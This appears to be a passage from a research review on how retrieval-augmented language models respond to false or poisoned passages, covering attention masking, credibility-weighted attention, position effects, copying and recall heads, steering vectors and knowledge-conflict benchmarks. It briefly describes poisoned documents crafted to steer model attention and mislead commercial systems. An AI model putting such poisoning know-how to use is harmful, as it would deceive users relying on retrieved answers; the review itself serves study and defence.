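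The difference is small but statistically significant. Dekel and colleagues attribute it to the false passage, but the mask also stops the true passages from influencing one another. If the false passage came last in this test, as it did by default, the true passages' influence on one another would have to explain the whole difference. A test that blocked only attention to the false passage would separate the two effects.

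When all the passages were true, the mask lowered the three models' accuracy by 3 to 7 points on HotpotQA questions that require facts from at least two documents. This is probably because the models had been trained with standard attention. After training with the mask on 1,000 examples, all three did at least as well as the original models. Llama's accuracy rose from 71% to 92%, compared with 78% for the original model. But the original model didn't get the same extra training, so much of Llama's gain may come from training on similar questions.

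### Reducing attention to doubtful passages

A third method, credibility-aware attention modification, weakens attention to less credible passages. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a credibility score for each passage, which another system has to provide. It rescales the scores so that the least credible passage gets 0 and the most credible gets 1. Each token in a passage takes that passage's score, and tokens outside the passages get a score of 1. In selected attention heads, the method multiplies each token's attention weight by its score, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

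For example, a head might give 50% of its weight to a false passage, 30% to a true one and 20% to the question. Multiplying these weights by credibility scores of 0 for the false passage and 1 for the true one, and leaving the question's weight unchanged, gives 0, 0.3 and 0.2. After rescaling, the true passage gets 60% and the question 40%. Because the lowest score always becomes 0, the method gives the least credible passage no weight in the selected heads.

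To select the heads, Deng and colleagues measured how much each one contributes to false answers. They recorded the probability P₀ of the wrong answer with a false passage in the prompt. They then blocked attention to that passage in a single head h and recorded the new probability P₁. The head's effect is the difference:

$$\text{IE}_h = P_0 - P_1$$

They averaged this effect over 100 questions and ranked the heads by it. Most of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B had almost no effect, but a minority had a clear one. The copying experiments in the next section examine such heads in more detail.

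The main tests combined four Wikipedia passages with one false passage written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions when the researchers supplied ideal credibility scores.

| Condition | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 7.2 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Four retrieved passages | 27.6 | 28.9 | 33.1 |
| Four retrieved and one false | 10.5 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
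| Same, false passage blocked in selected heads | 29.1 | 33.6 | 36.9 |
| Same, false passage blocked in all heads | 27.2 | 29.5 | 22.4 |

One false passage removed most or all of the benefit of the other four. Both Llama models did worse than they had without any passages. Blocking the false passage in the selected heads restored the lost accuracy, so the false passage must have affected the answers largely through those heads.

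The model even did slightly better with this method than when it was given only the four retrieved passages. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the false passages often mentioned the correct answer in order to deny it, for example by claiming that Einstein, not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics. The model could still get the correct name from the false passage through the other attention heads.

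Blocking the passage in all heads should have about the same effect as deleting it. For Qwen and Llama 2, the results were within a point of those with only the four retrieved passages. Llama 3 did much worse, and it remains unclear why.

The ideal scores identified the false passage, using information that real systems don't have. When GPT-3.5 assigned the scores instead, accuracy on Natural Questions was 23.1 to 30.7%, which was 1.4 to 4.1 points better than using the same scores to exclude passages below a threshold. This advantage is fairly small, but the method shows more clearly than attention scores can that attention to a false passage helps produce the false answer.

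Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest model in either set of experiments is the 70B version of Llama. Researchers outside the companies that run closed models can't edit those models' attention, so they can only change the text. *Eyes-on-Me* describes poisoned documents designed to steer attention. These documents succeeded 2.6 times as often as earlier attacks and also misled commercial systems, but part of that gain may come from better retrieval.

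### Position in the prompt

A passage's position can also affect how much attention it gets. In 2023, Liu and colleagues moved a relevant document to different places in a long prompt. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude answered best when the document was near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle. They called this "lost in the middle", and later studies found similar U-shaped accuracy curves in other models and tasks.

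Many researchers attributed the pattern to training or to position encodings, which tell a transformer the order of tokens. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) argues that the pattern is present before training. In an untrained model, queries and keys are random, so each token spreads its attention about evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much each of three tokens then contributes to the last position.

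| Model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

In one layer, the last position draws equally on all three tokens. In the second layer, it draws on vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens. The first token contributes 1/3 directly, 1/6 through the second token and 1/9 through the third, for a total of 0.61. More layers increase this share. Residual connections increase the last token's share, because they preserve part of its own vector at each layer (the last row assumes half). The middle token benefits from neither effect and has the smallest share.

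Chowdhury found the same U shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B model, with and without its position encoding. The shape remained after training, although the trained model also showed sharp peaks of influence at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change at each position would affect the final vector, and does not claim that this predicts whether a model answers correctly. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) adds that these two features of the design don't produce the pattern in every case. The result also depends on the data, the task and how the model uses the final vectors.

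Attention seems to partly explain the link between position and accuracy. In a 2024 experiment described in Chowdhury's review, Hsieh and colleagues estimated the part of attention that depends only on position and subtracted it. The models then made significantly better use of information in the middle of their input.

The effect is much weaker in ordinary retrieval, though. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) first repeated the controlled test with Qwen 2.5 7B, placing one relevant passage among four weak distractors, which lacked the answer and rarely misled the model. Accuracy was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.0% with it second and 82.7% with it last.

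They also tested hard distractors, which lack the answer but often prompt the model to give one anyway. They measured a distractor's effect as the probability that the model answers when it should say that the passages don't contain an answer. This probability was 36 to 44% when the hard distractor was at the beginning or end, and 28 to 34% when it was in the middle. The same positions therefore increased the effect of both useful and misleading passages. Hard distractors don't necessarily contain false statements, so this result may not fully apply to contaminated documents.

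Next, Cuconasu and colleagues gave four models the top five passages from a real search in five different orders. Some orders put the highest-ranked passages in the positions that the model favoured, and one was random. None of the others differed significantly from the random order. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy ranged only from 74.3% to 75.5%. The researchers' explanation is that searches rank relevant passages and hard distractors near the top together, so moving the top results to a favoured position helps both. With dense retrievers, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten. (The retrievers' own position bias is a separate matter, and *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In – or Learned from Data?* (2026) found that it carries through to the final answers.)

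An average over many questions can hide larger effects on individual ones, because an order that helps with one question may hurt with another. Position may also matter more for a passage known to be false than for retrieved passages in general. In Dekel and colleagues' test with standard attention, ten passages and the E5 retriever, Qwen 7B gave the planted answer to 48% of questions when the false passage came first, 47% when it came last, and 38% when its position was random. For Llama 8B, the rates were 36%, 40% and 36%, respectively. False passages were therefore somewhat more effective in a favoured position in some cases, but they often succeeded in other positions too.

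## Copying from the passage versus recalling from memory

Deng and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy by hiding the false passage from a minority of the model's attention heads. Research on how transformers copy text and recall facts helps explain what such heads do.

### Two routes to an answer

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a network that processes the vector at each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the vector that the next layer receives, and the last vector determines the score of each possible next token. One head can therefore raise the score of a planted answer while other parts of the model raise the score of the correct one.

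According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), a model recalls a fact in two steps. The vector at the subject's position in the question first gathers information about many related terms, which for "iPhone" might include Apple, telephones and Steve Jobs. The final position then attends to the subject and extracts the requested attribute, mostly through attention, with a smaller contribution from the MLPs. Copying also uses attention, but it reads from the passage instead of the subject's position in the question.

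Models use largely different attention heads to copy an answer from a passage and to recall one from memory. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, gave three small models passages with altered facts, such as one that put Seattle's Space Needle in New York. They then replaced the output of chosen components with output from an unrelated prompt. Replacing about ten heads reduced the average probability of an answer copied from the passage to below 5%, while a similar effect on answers recalled from memory required replacing more than 30. The MLPs also mattered more for recall.

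### A false passage, token by token

Suppose a prompt contains a false passage, "The maker of the iPhone is Sun Microsystems", followed by "Who is the maker of the iPhone? Answer:". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token.

1. While the model processes the passage, a head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token. The vector at "Microsystems" now records that "Sun" came just before.
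2. At "Answer:", the vector contains information about the question, including "maker" and "iPhone". A retrieval head gives its largest attention weight to "Sun" and raises that token's score. Meanwhile, the recall route raises the score of "Apple". If "Sun" ends up higher, the system writes "Sun".
3. "Sun" is now the last token. An induction head looks for a token that followed an earlier "Sun", finds "Microsystems", and raises its score. The system writes "Microsystems".

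By the third step, the passage and the model's memory no longer conflict. Memory may even help complete the false answer, because Sun Microsystems was a real company.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head by two operations, matching an earlier token and copying the one that followed it. The match depends on the token before the copied one and hardly at all on the copied token itself, so the head could copy an absurd name as readily as a plausible one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a mechanism simple enough that a model with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, learned it from artificial data.

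Models can also copy meaning without copying the exact words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head, which attends to the end of a word or name made of several tokens and copies it as a unit. When they disabled 32 heads of the ordinary type in Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Disabling heads of the second type made the model worse at translating and producing synonyms. A model could presumably use these heads to restate a false passage in new words, although the study did not test false passages.

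### What the copying heads look for

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified retrieval heads by hiding a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asking the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token when the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was the one the model wrote next. A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token sentence had a retrieval score of 0.9. Only 3 to 6% of heads averaged above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head.

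One hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. A model with its retrieval heads disabled suggested visiting the Golden Gate Bridge instead, perhaps from memory. Disabling 50 retrieval heads brought every tested model's score on this kind of task below 50%, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. Disabling retrieval heads made little difference on benchmark questions that Mistral-7B answered without written reasoning, presumably because those answers came mostly from its weights.

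The set of active retrieval heads also changes as the model writes. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that about 13 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 copied at least once. Disabling the heads active at each step did far more damage than disabling the same number from a fixed list. It would therefore be hard to stop a model from copying false text by disabling a short list of heads.

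In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what such heads search for, aiming to use a model's own heads to find evidence in long documents. They processed questions and documents separately, measured how strongly each head matched the question's tokens to the answer, and kept the best 16 heads.

In Llama 3.1 8B, these heads mostly look up the question's tokens in the document. When a token from the question also appeared in the document, the 16 heads gave 9.0% of that token's attention to the token right after the match, compared with 0.4% for other heads and 0.05% expected by chance. Induction heads show the same pattern. The heads in Qwen2.5 7B attended to the matching token itself instead.

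Ma and colleagues then disabled the heads while the models answered questions about documents of 32,000 tokens. Llama's score fell from 82.5 to 54.4. For comparison, they disabled 23 random sets of 16 heads from the same layers, and the median score was 79.3. Qwen's score fell from 71.5 to 44.1, compared with a median of 64.2 for random sets. These larger drops show that the models rely on these heads to use what is in a document.

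The heads are worse at finding evidence that shares no token with the question. In one task, five statements pass a value from one variable to the next, and only the first contains the value in the question. The heads found the first statement but never selected all five. Adding the missing statements to the selected text raised Llama's score from 35.8 to 98.8, so the model could use the evidence when it had all of it.

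However, the heads must match some meanings as well as words, because they also help on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the evidence share no words and are linked only by association. Llama scored 34.8% when given text that the 16 heads selected from 8,000 tokens, compared with 9.0% for text selected by keyword search and 31.7% for the whole text.

The study did not test false text, but its results suggest why a model might easily copy from a false passage. A passage that names the question's subject right next to a planted answer provides the match these heads respond to. The same wording helps a passage rank highly in the search, so it could make a false passage more likely to be both retrieved and copied. A true passage with the same wording would have the same advantage, and nothing in the analysis indicates that the heads respond more strongly to false text.

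### Context heads and memory heads

Early work suggested a simple split between attention heads. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) sorted them into context heads, which promote the passage's answer, and memory heads, which promote the stored one. On this view, disabling one group would push the model towards the other source. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) described a similar competition between copying and recall, in which a few heads largely determined which answer the model gave.

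Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that an attention head's role depends on the passage. They built a test set, ParaConflict, with two kinds of false text, a single sentence with the answer swapped and a coherent paragraph supporting the same wrong answer. Using questions about capital cities, they ranked the heads of a small Gemma model by their influence when the false text was a single sentence. Two of the top four reversed their role when it was a paragraph. Intervening on one of these two heads raised the probability of the passage's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

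Interventions that work separately can also cancel each other. With the coherent paragraphs, the probability of the correct answer was 0.03 without any intervention, 0.12 with the best single one and 0.24 with the best three. With the best ten, it fell to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong suggest that a head's role depends on the input it receives from earlier layers, which other interventions change. They got good results by choosing heads that had the desired effect in every kind of conflict and first measuring their outputs in a separate run. So some heads are reliable enough to use, but a ranking of heads based on one type of false passage may not apply to another.

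Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the heads that favour correct answers detect facts at all. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, they repeated the experiments of Ortu and colleagues on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. The prompts stated a falsehood and then repeated the start of the sentence, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 completed 412 of 10,000 prompts with the correct answer. When the researchers multiplied by ten the attention that two heads gave to the false answer, the number rose to 5,274.

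The two heads apparently suppress copying whether the text is true or false. When the first sentence contained the true answer, the same change made GPT-2 repeat it less than 70% of the time.

Many of the corrected answers may not have come from memory either. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the answer, as a car model's name may contain its maker's name. With the two heads strengthened, GPT-2 correctly answered 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In that second group, 45% of its answers were neither the true one nor the planted one. The gap was much smaller for Pythia, a larger model.

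In a second re-examination, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found that the correct answer was often not GPT-2's top prediction even without the false sentence. The original prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model knew, but it ranked the correct answer first for just 5,179 of the 10,000. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one head that strongly supported the false answer, while support for the correct answer was spread over many heads. This fits Basu and colleagues' finding that answers from memory depend on more components.

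### Steering between copying and recall

Researchers can also influence the choice by adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it processes a prompt. Since the prompt stays the same, they know that the vector caused any change in the answer.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, did this with three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first wrote pairs of sentences that contained the same wrong answer. Elkhorn Ridge, for example, is in Antarctica. One sentence located it in the Americas, and the other mentioned the Americas only as a source of garden seeds. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each type of sentence and took the difference:

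$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is a hidden state, h′ is the same state after steering, and α sets the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards recall and a negative α pushes it towards copying.

To test steering towards recall, the researchers used questions that the models could answer from memory and added an authoritative false sentence. Without steering, the models almost never answered correctly. With α = 30 at the best layer, Gemma 2 2B answered correctly 66% of the time on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. To test steering towards copying, they used vague sentences that the models normally ignored. With α = −3, Gemma gave the planted answer up to 34% of the time.

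Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Steering towards copying took a smaller α, barely reduced fluency, and worked whether they changed the hidden states at the question's subject, the planted answer or the last token. Steering towards recall needed a larger α, which often damaged fluency, and it worked only at the planted answer. There it reduced later attention to the planted answer and increased attention to the question's subject. At the other two positions, it made copying less common but did not bring back the correct answer.

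"Easier" here refers to the size, location and side effects of the change, not how often it succeeded. The two tests used different sentences, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. The values of α are also hard to compare because the best layers differed and each layer has its own vector. The prompt also included an instruction to copy an exact answer from the passage if it contained one, which may have made copying the default before any steering.

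Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used a similar method on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models each question alone and again after a false sentence. For example, they asked "What is the capital of France?" with and without a sentence that gave the capital as Lyon. They subtracted the average hidden state at the last token with the false sentence from the average without it, to get a direction from the passage's answer towards the stored one. They then added a multiple of this direction to the hidden states at one layer.

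A direction made this way might only reflect whether the prompt contains a passage at all. To check, the researchers made two control directions, one from passages that supported the correct answer and one from irrelevant passages. The table shows how often the models answered from memory, despite a conflicting passage, when steered with each direction.

| Source of the direction | ParaConflict | CounterFact | MacNoise | MemoTrap |
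|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 15.9% | 36.0% | 46.2% | 67.1% |
| Conflicting passages | 86.5% | 54.4% | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Supporting passages | 72.6% | 46.1% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Irrelevant passages | 74.0% | 49.1% | 62.1% | 75.3% |

The direction from conflicting passages worked best every time, so it seems to contain something specific to conflicts. But the controls also had large effects. On ParaConflict, the better control produced a gain of 58 percentage points, compared with 71 for the conflict direction. On the other sets, it produced about half to three quarters of the conflict direction's gain. Much of the steering may therefore work by making the model respond as if it had no passage.

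The two steering studies found different results about where recall can be restored. Farahani and colleagues found that steering at the last token was too late to restore recall, whereas Lou and colleagues changed only the last token and restored many correct answers. The studies used different models, vectors and prompts, and neither group explains the discrepancy. The claim that recall returns only through the planted answer may hold only for the smaller models or for that vector.

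Steering towards memory reduced accuracy when there was no conflicting passage. On questions that the models had answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the test set.

Steering a model towards the passage can look like an improvement even when the passage is false. Lou and colleagues tested this steering on RGB, a retrieval benchmark with deliberately false documents. They describe success there as using the supplied evidence over a plausible answer from memory. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%, but an answer that follows a false document would not help a user who wants the truth.

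### How documents change the hidden states

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied hidden states without altering them. They used larger models than the steering studies, including Gemma 3 27B, and documents from a real search. GPT-5 labelled each of these documents relevant if it supported the correct answer, or distracting if it was on topic but did not. Random documents came from searches for other questions. They then compared the hidden states at the prompt's last token.

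Random documents moved the hidden states furthest from their positions without a document. In Llama 4, prompts with random documents were distinguishable by layer 23. The hidden states for relevant and distracting documents did not begin to separate until about layer 35, and still overlapped somewhat at the end. A false passage on the right topic probably resembles both types, so this overlap may be one reason models have trouble rejecting it. However, distracting documents need not be false, and Yeh and Li did not test false ones separately.

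The table shows Gemma's answers to trivia questions that it could answer correctly without a document. The base model has not been trained to follow instructions.

| Document | Base: correct | Base: wrong | Base: declined | Instruction-tuned: correct | Instruction-tuned: wrong | Instruction-tuned: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 79.5% | 15.8% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 29.7% | 61.8% |
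| Random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

The instruction-tuned model almost always declined to answer when the document was random. With a distracting document, it gave a wrong answer to nearly 30% of the questions it could answer without one. Adding a relevant document mostly solved the problem. With one relevant and three distracting documents, the model answered 82.6% correctly.

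Relevant documents moved the hidden states only slightly, and in later layers the states came closer to those produced without a document. Yeh and Li interpret this as stored knowledge becoming dominant in the later layers. This is doubtful as a general account, because a relevant document led the instruction-tuned Gemma to the correct answer on 65.2% of the trivia questions it could not answer alone. An answer can therefore change even when the hidden states move little, and a false passage might also change an answer without moving them much.

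### From one-fact conflicts to real documents

The steering experiments show that a model that repeats a false passage often still has the correct answer stored, but the passage overrides it. Changing the model's hidden states, while keeping the passage and question the same, made it give the correct answer. Steering cannot recover facts that the model never learned.

How often a model repeats false text from the passage depends heavily on the form of the test. Campregher and colleagues repeated the false sentence almost word for word in the question, which makes copying especially easy. When they first introduced the subject in a separate sentence and left the second sentence unchanged, GPT-2's correct answers rose from 412 to 2,186 without any change to its attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?",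 the false answer's score fell markedly. Tests that repeat the false sentence therefore probably overstate how often models adopt false text when answering ordinary questions.

Many of these experiments also use single-token answers because they are easy to track through the layers. But Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, point out that real systems rarely copy text exactly and more often paraphrase and combine what they retrieve. If a false document says that a drug is safe for children, the error may appear in an answer as a recommended dose, with no planted name to trace. Attention heads identified by their exact copying of text would probably explain only part of such an answer.

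A conflict over one fact also involves only two sources, the passage and the model's memory. A search system often returns several passages, and some may contain the correct answer. Steering the model towards the passages doesn't determine which one it should follow, and steering it away from them could make it ignore the correct ones too. For example, the heads that Campregher and colleagues strengthened also made GPT-2 less likely to repeat a true statement.

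## When a false passage overrides a correct answer

How much a model should rely on a retrieved passage that contradicts its stored knowledge depends on how reliable each source is. A model would keep repeating outdated facts if it rejected all such passages, but would repeat errors in the corpus if it accepted them all.

### How far a model should defer

Suppose the model's closed-book answer is right with probability m, the passage is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the probability that it is the passage is

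$$P(\text{passage right}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + m(1-p)}$$

If a model is right 90% of the time and the passages in a fairly clean corpus are right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 questions only the passage is right on 95 and only the model on 45. Following the passage is therefore correct in 95 of 140 such conflicts, or 68%. If contamination reduces the passages' accuracy to 70%, only the passage is right on 70 questions and only the model on 270, so keeping the model's answer is correct in 270 of 340 conflicts, or 79%.

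The calculation leaves out questions on which both sources are wrong, 5 in the first case and 30 in the second. If the sources disagreed on all of them, the two figures would fall to 66% and 73%, which doesn't change the better choice in either case.

The passage is the better choice whenever p is greater than m. The table gives the probability that the passage is right for three levels of knowledge.

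| Model's accuracy on this kind of question | Passages 95% right | Passages 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 21% |
| 50% | 95% | 70% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% |

Even in the contaminated corpus, a model should follow the passage on subjects it knows little about. Applying a single rule to all questions is much less accurate than choosing the correct source for each one. In the first example, always following the passage yields 95% correct answers and always ignoring it yields 90%, while choosing the correct source whenever there is one would yield 99.5%. In the contaminated corpus, the corresponding figures are 70%, 90% and 97%.

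The relevant p is the accuracy of the passages that reach the model, which can be much lower than the accuracy of the corpus, as the retrieval tests showed. If an attacker has targeted the question, p may be close to zero.

To decide well when to defer to a passage, a model would have to estimate both numbers for each question. Experiments can test whether it follows passages less often when it knows the answer better or when the passage is less believable, though such a pattern would be only indirect evidence that it makes these estimates.

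### Confidence and the size of the error

In *How faithful are RAG models?*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) built a test set, later named ClashEval, to study when a false passage overrides a model's correct answer. It has about 1,300 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and cities. For each question, the researchers changed the answer in a correct passage by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed each name slightly, significantly and comically. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface.

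GPT-4 followed the altered passage less often when it was more confident in the answer it gave without the passage. Confidence was measured as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of that answer. In a linear fit, the rate of following the passage fell by 2.3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in confidence, averaged over the six subjects. The drop was largest for dates, at 4.5 points, and smallest for news, at 1.0. GPT-4 also followed the passage less often when the error in it was larger. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B showed the same trends.

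Both trends are in the right direction, but the one for confidence is modest. The average line falls by only 23 points between no confidence and complete confidence. The researchers set the size of the error, so they know that it caused the change. They only observed confidence, so that trend could come from other differences between the questions a model answers confidently and the rest.

In most of the conflicts in this test, GPT-4's answer without a passage was already wrong. It agreed with the reference answer on only 34.7% of the questions without a passage, and on 94% with the unaltered passage. Following an altered passage often meant replacing one wrong answer with another, so the rate at which GPT-4 did this is closer to false-answer adoption than to the misleading rate.

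In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 32 times without a passage. They called a fact highly known if at least 85% of the replies were right, weakly known if fewer than 30% were, and unknown if none were. They then gave the model ClashEval passages with dates moved by 20 to 200 years. On highly known facts, the model soon rejected the passage as the error grew. On weakly known and unknown facts, it followed the passage more than 70% of the time even when the error was largest.

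Following the passage is reasonable when the model has no competing answer, but some of these errors were detectable without one. In one example, the passage dated a census in an Iranian village to 2106. A model could reject that date without knowing the correct one, because 2106 is in the future.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. In the first column, the models relied on their own knowledge, and in the others, the passage contained a false date.

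| Model | Own knowledge | 20 years off | 40 years | 60 years | 100 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 15.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.0 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 47.7 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 38.3 | 55.0 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 23.3 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 57.0 | 61.7 |

Each column for false dates rests on only about 60 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. Every model lost much of its accuracy when the date was wrong by 20 years. When the date was wrong by 200 years, the two stronger models were more accurate than when they answered from their own knowledge, perhaps because the rest of the passage helped them work out the right period. The weaker models lost accuracy at every size of error.

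A model's confidence is a usable signal of what it knows. Across five models, more than 88% of answers given with a confidence of at least 0.90 belonged to highly known facts. Zhou and colleagues combined this signal with a debate between two copies of the model about whether the passage was reliable. On a test in which half the passages were false, the combination improved overall accuracy over ordinary prompting for four of the five models. So ordinary prompting seems to leave some of this signal unused.

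### Plausibility and the task

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied how believable the contradiction was and what the model was supposed to do with the passage. They began with questions that have more than one documented answer and identified the answer each model gave consistently across differently worded prompts. Each model then saw a passage that agreed with its answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one. If a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, for example, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

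In one task, the prompt told the model to rely only on its own knowledge and treat the passage as a possible distraction. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. Stronger and weaker wordings of the instruction changed the overall scores but not the order of the three conditions.

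The fall to 33.7% shows how hard it is for a model to disregard a plausible passage, even when told to. GPT-5.2 did not necessarily adopt falsehoods in the other cases, because the plausible contradictions came from real documents and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the model's earlier answer, whether or not it was true. Some of the changed answers were presumably as defensible as the originals.

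The opposite task asked the models to ignore their own knowledge and answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its own answer. It thus used the source it should have ignored in both tasks. When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, conflict between the passage and prior knowledge made little difference.

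Small models also handle conflicts differently depending on the task. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters false statements about world capitals and Olympic winners. The models mostly kept their own answers about capitals but adopted the false Olympic winners, which fits the pattern for well-known and obscure facts. When told that a function they had used in a piece of code was deprecated, the models usually kept using it. Larger models kept their own knowledge more often on the factual questions, but in coding they followed the prompt more often than the smallest model.

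### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two well-known studies seem to disagree about how readily models give up their answers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) found in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* that models often ignored the passage. The researchers replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type, so that one altered passage said the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. A model that had answered "Germany" from the original passage often gave the same answer when shown the altered one.

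Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer, instead of editing an existing one, and found that models usually followed the passage. One such passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace, and cited a government website as proof.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tries to reconcile the two by proposing that the main influence on a model depends on the situation. When the prompt contains only a passage and a question, the quality of the passage matters most. When the model has already stated its own answer, or the prompt contains evidence for it, the outcome depends mainly on how well the model knows the fact. When the task specifies which source to use, that instruction has the most influence.

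Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions about films, books and people. In the simplest prompt, a false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" came directly before the question. Another prompt showed the model's own closed-book answer as its previous turn, followed by a user message reporting that a new source disagreed. In a separate test with 100 questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models gave the planted answer. In cells with two figures, the first is for the least popular third of subjects and the second for the most popular third.

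| Model | False sentence alone | After stating its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 50.6% |

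Popularity made almost no difference with the false sentence alone, except for Llama. It mattered much more after the model had stated its own answer, although Gemini still nearly always switched to the planted one. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the planted answer every time.

Another variant measured something close to the misleading rate. The message containing the false sentence also included a reminder of the model's earlier answer. On questions that the models had answered correctly closed-book, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time, Gemini 96.2%, Claude 93.2%, DeepSeek 77.5% and Llama 56.6%.

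These rates are very high, but the prompt may have contributed to them. A user who writes that David Nutter directed a film and then asks who directed it could be setting a reading exercise. The rates dropped sharply when the prompt asked for the models' own knowledge, which shows that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could still give their own answers in most cases. By default, they answered from the supplied sentence, as if the user wanted them to.

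### Whether coherence explains the disagreement

*Three Regimes* places both older studies in its first situation, which involves a single passage, and attributes their disagreement to how coherent the false passages were. When a false passage is made by swapping a name, the rest of the text still points to the original answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a passage names London as the capital of the United States but still mentions the Washington Monument. A passage written from scratch contains no such clues.

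Jeripity Venkata reports that models kept their own answer 47% of the time in the 2021 study and followed the passage 96% of the time in the later one, and calls this a gap of 49 points. But the first figure counts answers kept and the second counts passages followed, so the gap on a common scale is closer to 43 points. The text of the 2021 paper also gives no overall figure of 47%. It reports that models returned the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, and up to 75% after training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

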